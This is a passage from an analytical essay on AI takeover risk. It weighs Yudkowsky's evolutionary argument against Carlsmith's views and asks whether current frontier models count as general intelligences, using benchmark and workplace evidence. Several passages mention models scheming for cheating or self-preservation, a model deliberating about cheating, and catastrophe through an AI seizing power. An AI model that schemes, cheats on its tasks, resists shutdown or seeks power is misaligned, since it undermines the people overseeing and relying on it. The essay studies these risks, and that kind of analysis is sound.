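Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a single point after which mistakes become fatal. They use Microsoft as an example of something between powerless and all-powerful, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in this middle range, where people can observe problems and fix them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Whether it does depends largely on how gradual takeoff is, and the human case doesn't settle that either.

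They are right that a theory is untestable if its defenders count every well-behaved model as not yet dangerous enough. The defenders need to specify in advance what they expect to see before the danger arrives. Carlsmith suggested one such sign: if AI models have alien goals, some should be clever enough to notice that they want a different world from the one humans want, and to conclude that they should scheme to get it. They could do this long before they had a realistic chance of succeeding. Carlsmith said in 2025 that people had seen models scheme in connection with cheating or self-preservation, but not for this reason. He would change his mind if this kind of scheming appeared.

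Carlsmith also distinguished between giving the same system new options and making it more intelligent. He gave the example of a simulated human brain that people get to know well before they trust it with something important. It would be unwise to give it an untested intelligence-boosting drug just as they hand it that responsibility. He thinks developers could learn much more about future behaviour if they kept the two changes apart.

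Human intelligence and human options mostly grew at different times. Brains didn't grow between the start of farming and the invention of contraception, while people's options grew enormously. So Yudkowsky's one data point is mostly about familiar minds getting new options, which Carlsmith considers the safer change. It is a reason to test carefully for the effects of that change, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a mind becomes far more intelligent.

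### Are today's models a second case?

If today's leading models are generally intelligent, Yudkowsky's "one data point" has become at least two. Several prominent people think they are, or nearly are. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have never agreed on one. Brockman and Huang also run companies that profit from the claim. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, called Anthropic's Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI".

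The systems' achievements are better evidence than these statements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that the same model can use a computer, write software and do scientific work. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI also published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By its account, a more capable, unreleased model found the proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society notes that nobody should therefore credit all of OpenAI's results to a single system.

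It's hard to show that a model can handle domains that had no part in producing its abilities, because its training data covers almost everything. The most relevant test is probably ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the aim. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

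Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software that connects models to the test, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher score doesn't seem unfair. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is an AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports other researchers' concerns that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimized prompts.

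Long tasks expose another weakness. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on why people hesitate to call GPT-6 an AGI, says that the model can work alone for 12 hours with a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes with an 80 percent one. If the model were equally likely to fail in each minute of work, the time would fall only to a little under four hours. The steeper drop suggests that it fails at some fairly short tasks while completing other, much longer ones.

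Huxiu adds that Astra invents useful notation for unfamiliar environments but discards it after each task, so it doesn't build up skills. This matters more for the speed inference than for the definition. A person who couldn't form lasting memories might still reason well about a new problem, but a species of such people would never have got from stone tools to industry.

Epoch AI also tests models on ordinary office work that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. One reason is that benchmarks tend to include only work that is easy to grade (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In February 2026, an AI failed every task that one Epoch AI researcher gave it. By October, the two best models scored 65 percent on average. A month later, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, and none met the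 standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

This result shows that the models can't yet replace Epoch AI's staff, but not that they lack general intelligence, since most people couldn't replace those staff either. Huxiu also mentions a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months, but plenty of human shopkeepers have done worse. The tendency to settle for a first attempt matters more, because it may affect many kinds of work.

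People can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, so Huxiu is wrong to conclude from the continuing debate that AGI can't have arrived. Huxiu itself counts at least four incompatible definitions of AGI, based on economic value, efficient learning, a profile of mental abilities, and speeding up research. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, also thinks the meaning of the term has slipped.

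Today's best models seem to qualify as general intelligences under the definition used here, though their abilities are much more uneven than people's. Anyone who denies this has less reason to cite the models' good behaviour as evidence of how general intelligences behave. Accepting that they qualify doesn't refute Yudkowsky, however. In his account, humans kept serving the criterion for a long time after they became generally intelligent, and stopped only shortly before they became very powerful. He could say that AI models are now at a stage like early farming. If so, they are a second case whose outcome nobody knows yet.

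### A case that depends on the first

Even if AI reached general intelligence, it wouldn't be a second case independent of human evolution. AI models learn from text that humans wrote, and humans design them, choose their rewards and decide which versions to keep. Two cases with a correlation of 0.5, for example, count as only about 1.3 independent cases. More models add little evidence, since companies train them on similar text by similar methods.

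AI models' dependence on human text and human trainers matters more for some inferences than for others. Their success is almost no evidence of how often blind processes produce intelligence, since a planet where intelligence never evolved would have no text to train on and nobody to do the training. For the inference about speed, the models' steady rise through the human range could partly reflect their training material, because people have written a great deal at every level from beginner to expert and much less about what lies beyond expert level.

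For the inference about goals, whether a model's goals match its reward is a separate question from what those goals are like. Human text strongly affects what the goals are like, because the model learns from it what people want and how they behave. It has less influence over whether the goals match the reward, since a model could pick up thoroughly human ambitions and still want something its developers never rewarded. AI models are therefore fairly good additional evidence about whether optimizers produce mismatches, but poor evidence about what a mind would want if it had learned nothing from humans.

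In his talk, Carlsmith thought a model's motives might turn out more human than people expect, because a model trained on human text has human concepts such as goodness available to structure them. He interpreted even the hostile coding model this way.

He still found it plausible that AI models will have partly alien motives, because they are built so differently from people. In transcripts that OpenAI published, a model deciding whether to cheat repeated strange phrases about illusions and marinade, which is not how people usually think about cheating. But he denied that alien motives must lead to disaster. Image-recognition systems classify most new pictures well, even though someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that they mistake it for a school bus, which no person would do. A catastrophe would require an AI to go wrong in the situations that matter most, and in a way that involved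 seizing power.

Human motives wouldn't guarantee safety either. Carlsmith wouldn't trust a human with unlimited power over the universe. He also pointed out that an AI's situation would be deeply abnormal for a person, and that some of the safety measures people want for AI would be unethical if applied to humans. A model that has learned to react as people do might resent those measures. A commenter on the Mechanize essay thought the debate about alien motives was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

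Models' dependence on human text may also weaken. If developers come to rely more on rewards and less on imitation, new models will be more independent of the human case, and the reassurance people take from human-like behaviour will apply less to them. AlphaZero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Nobody is known to have produced a general intelligence that way. A general intelligence that had never learned from people would be much closer to a separate case, but we would also have the least basis for predicting its goals.
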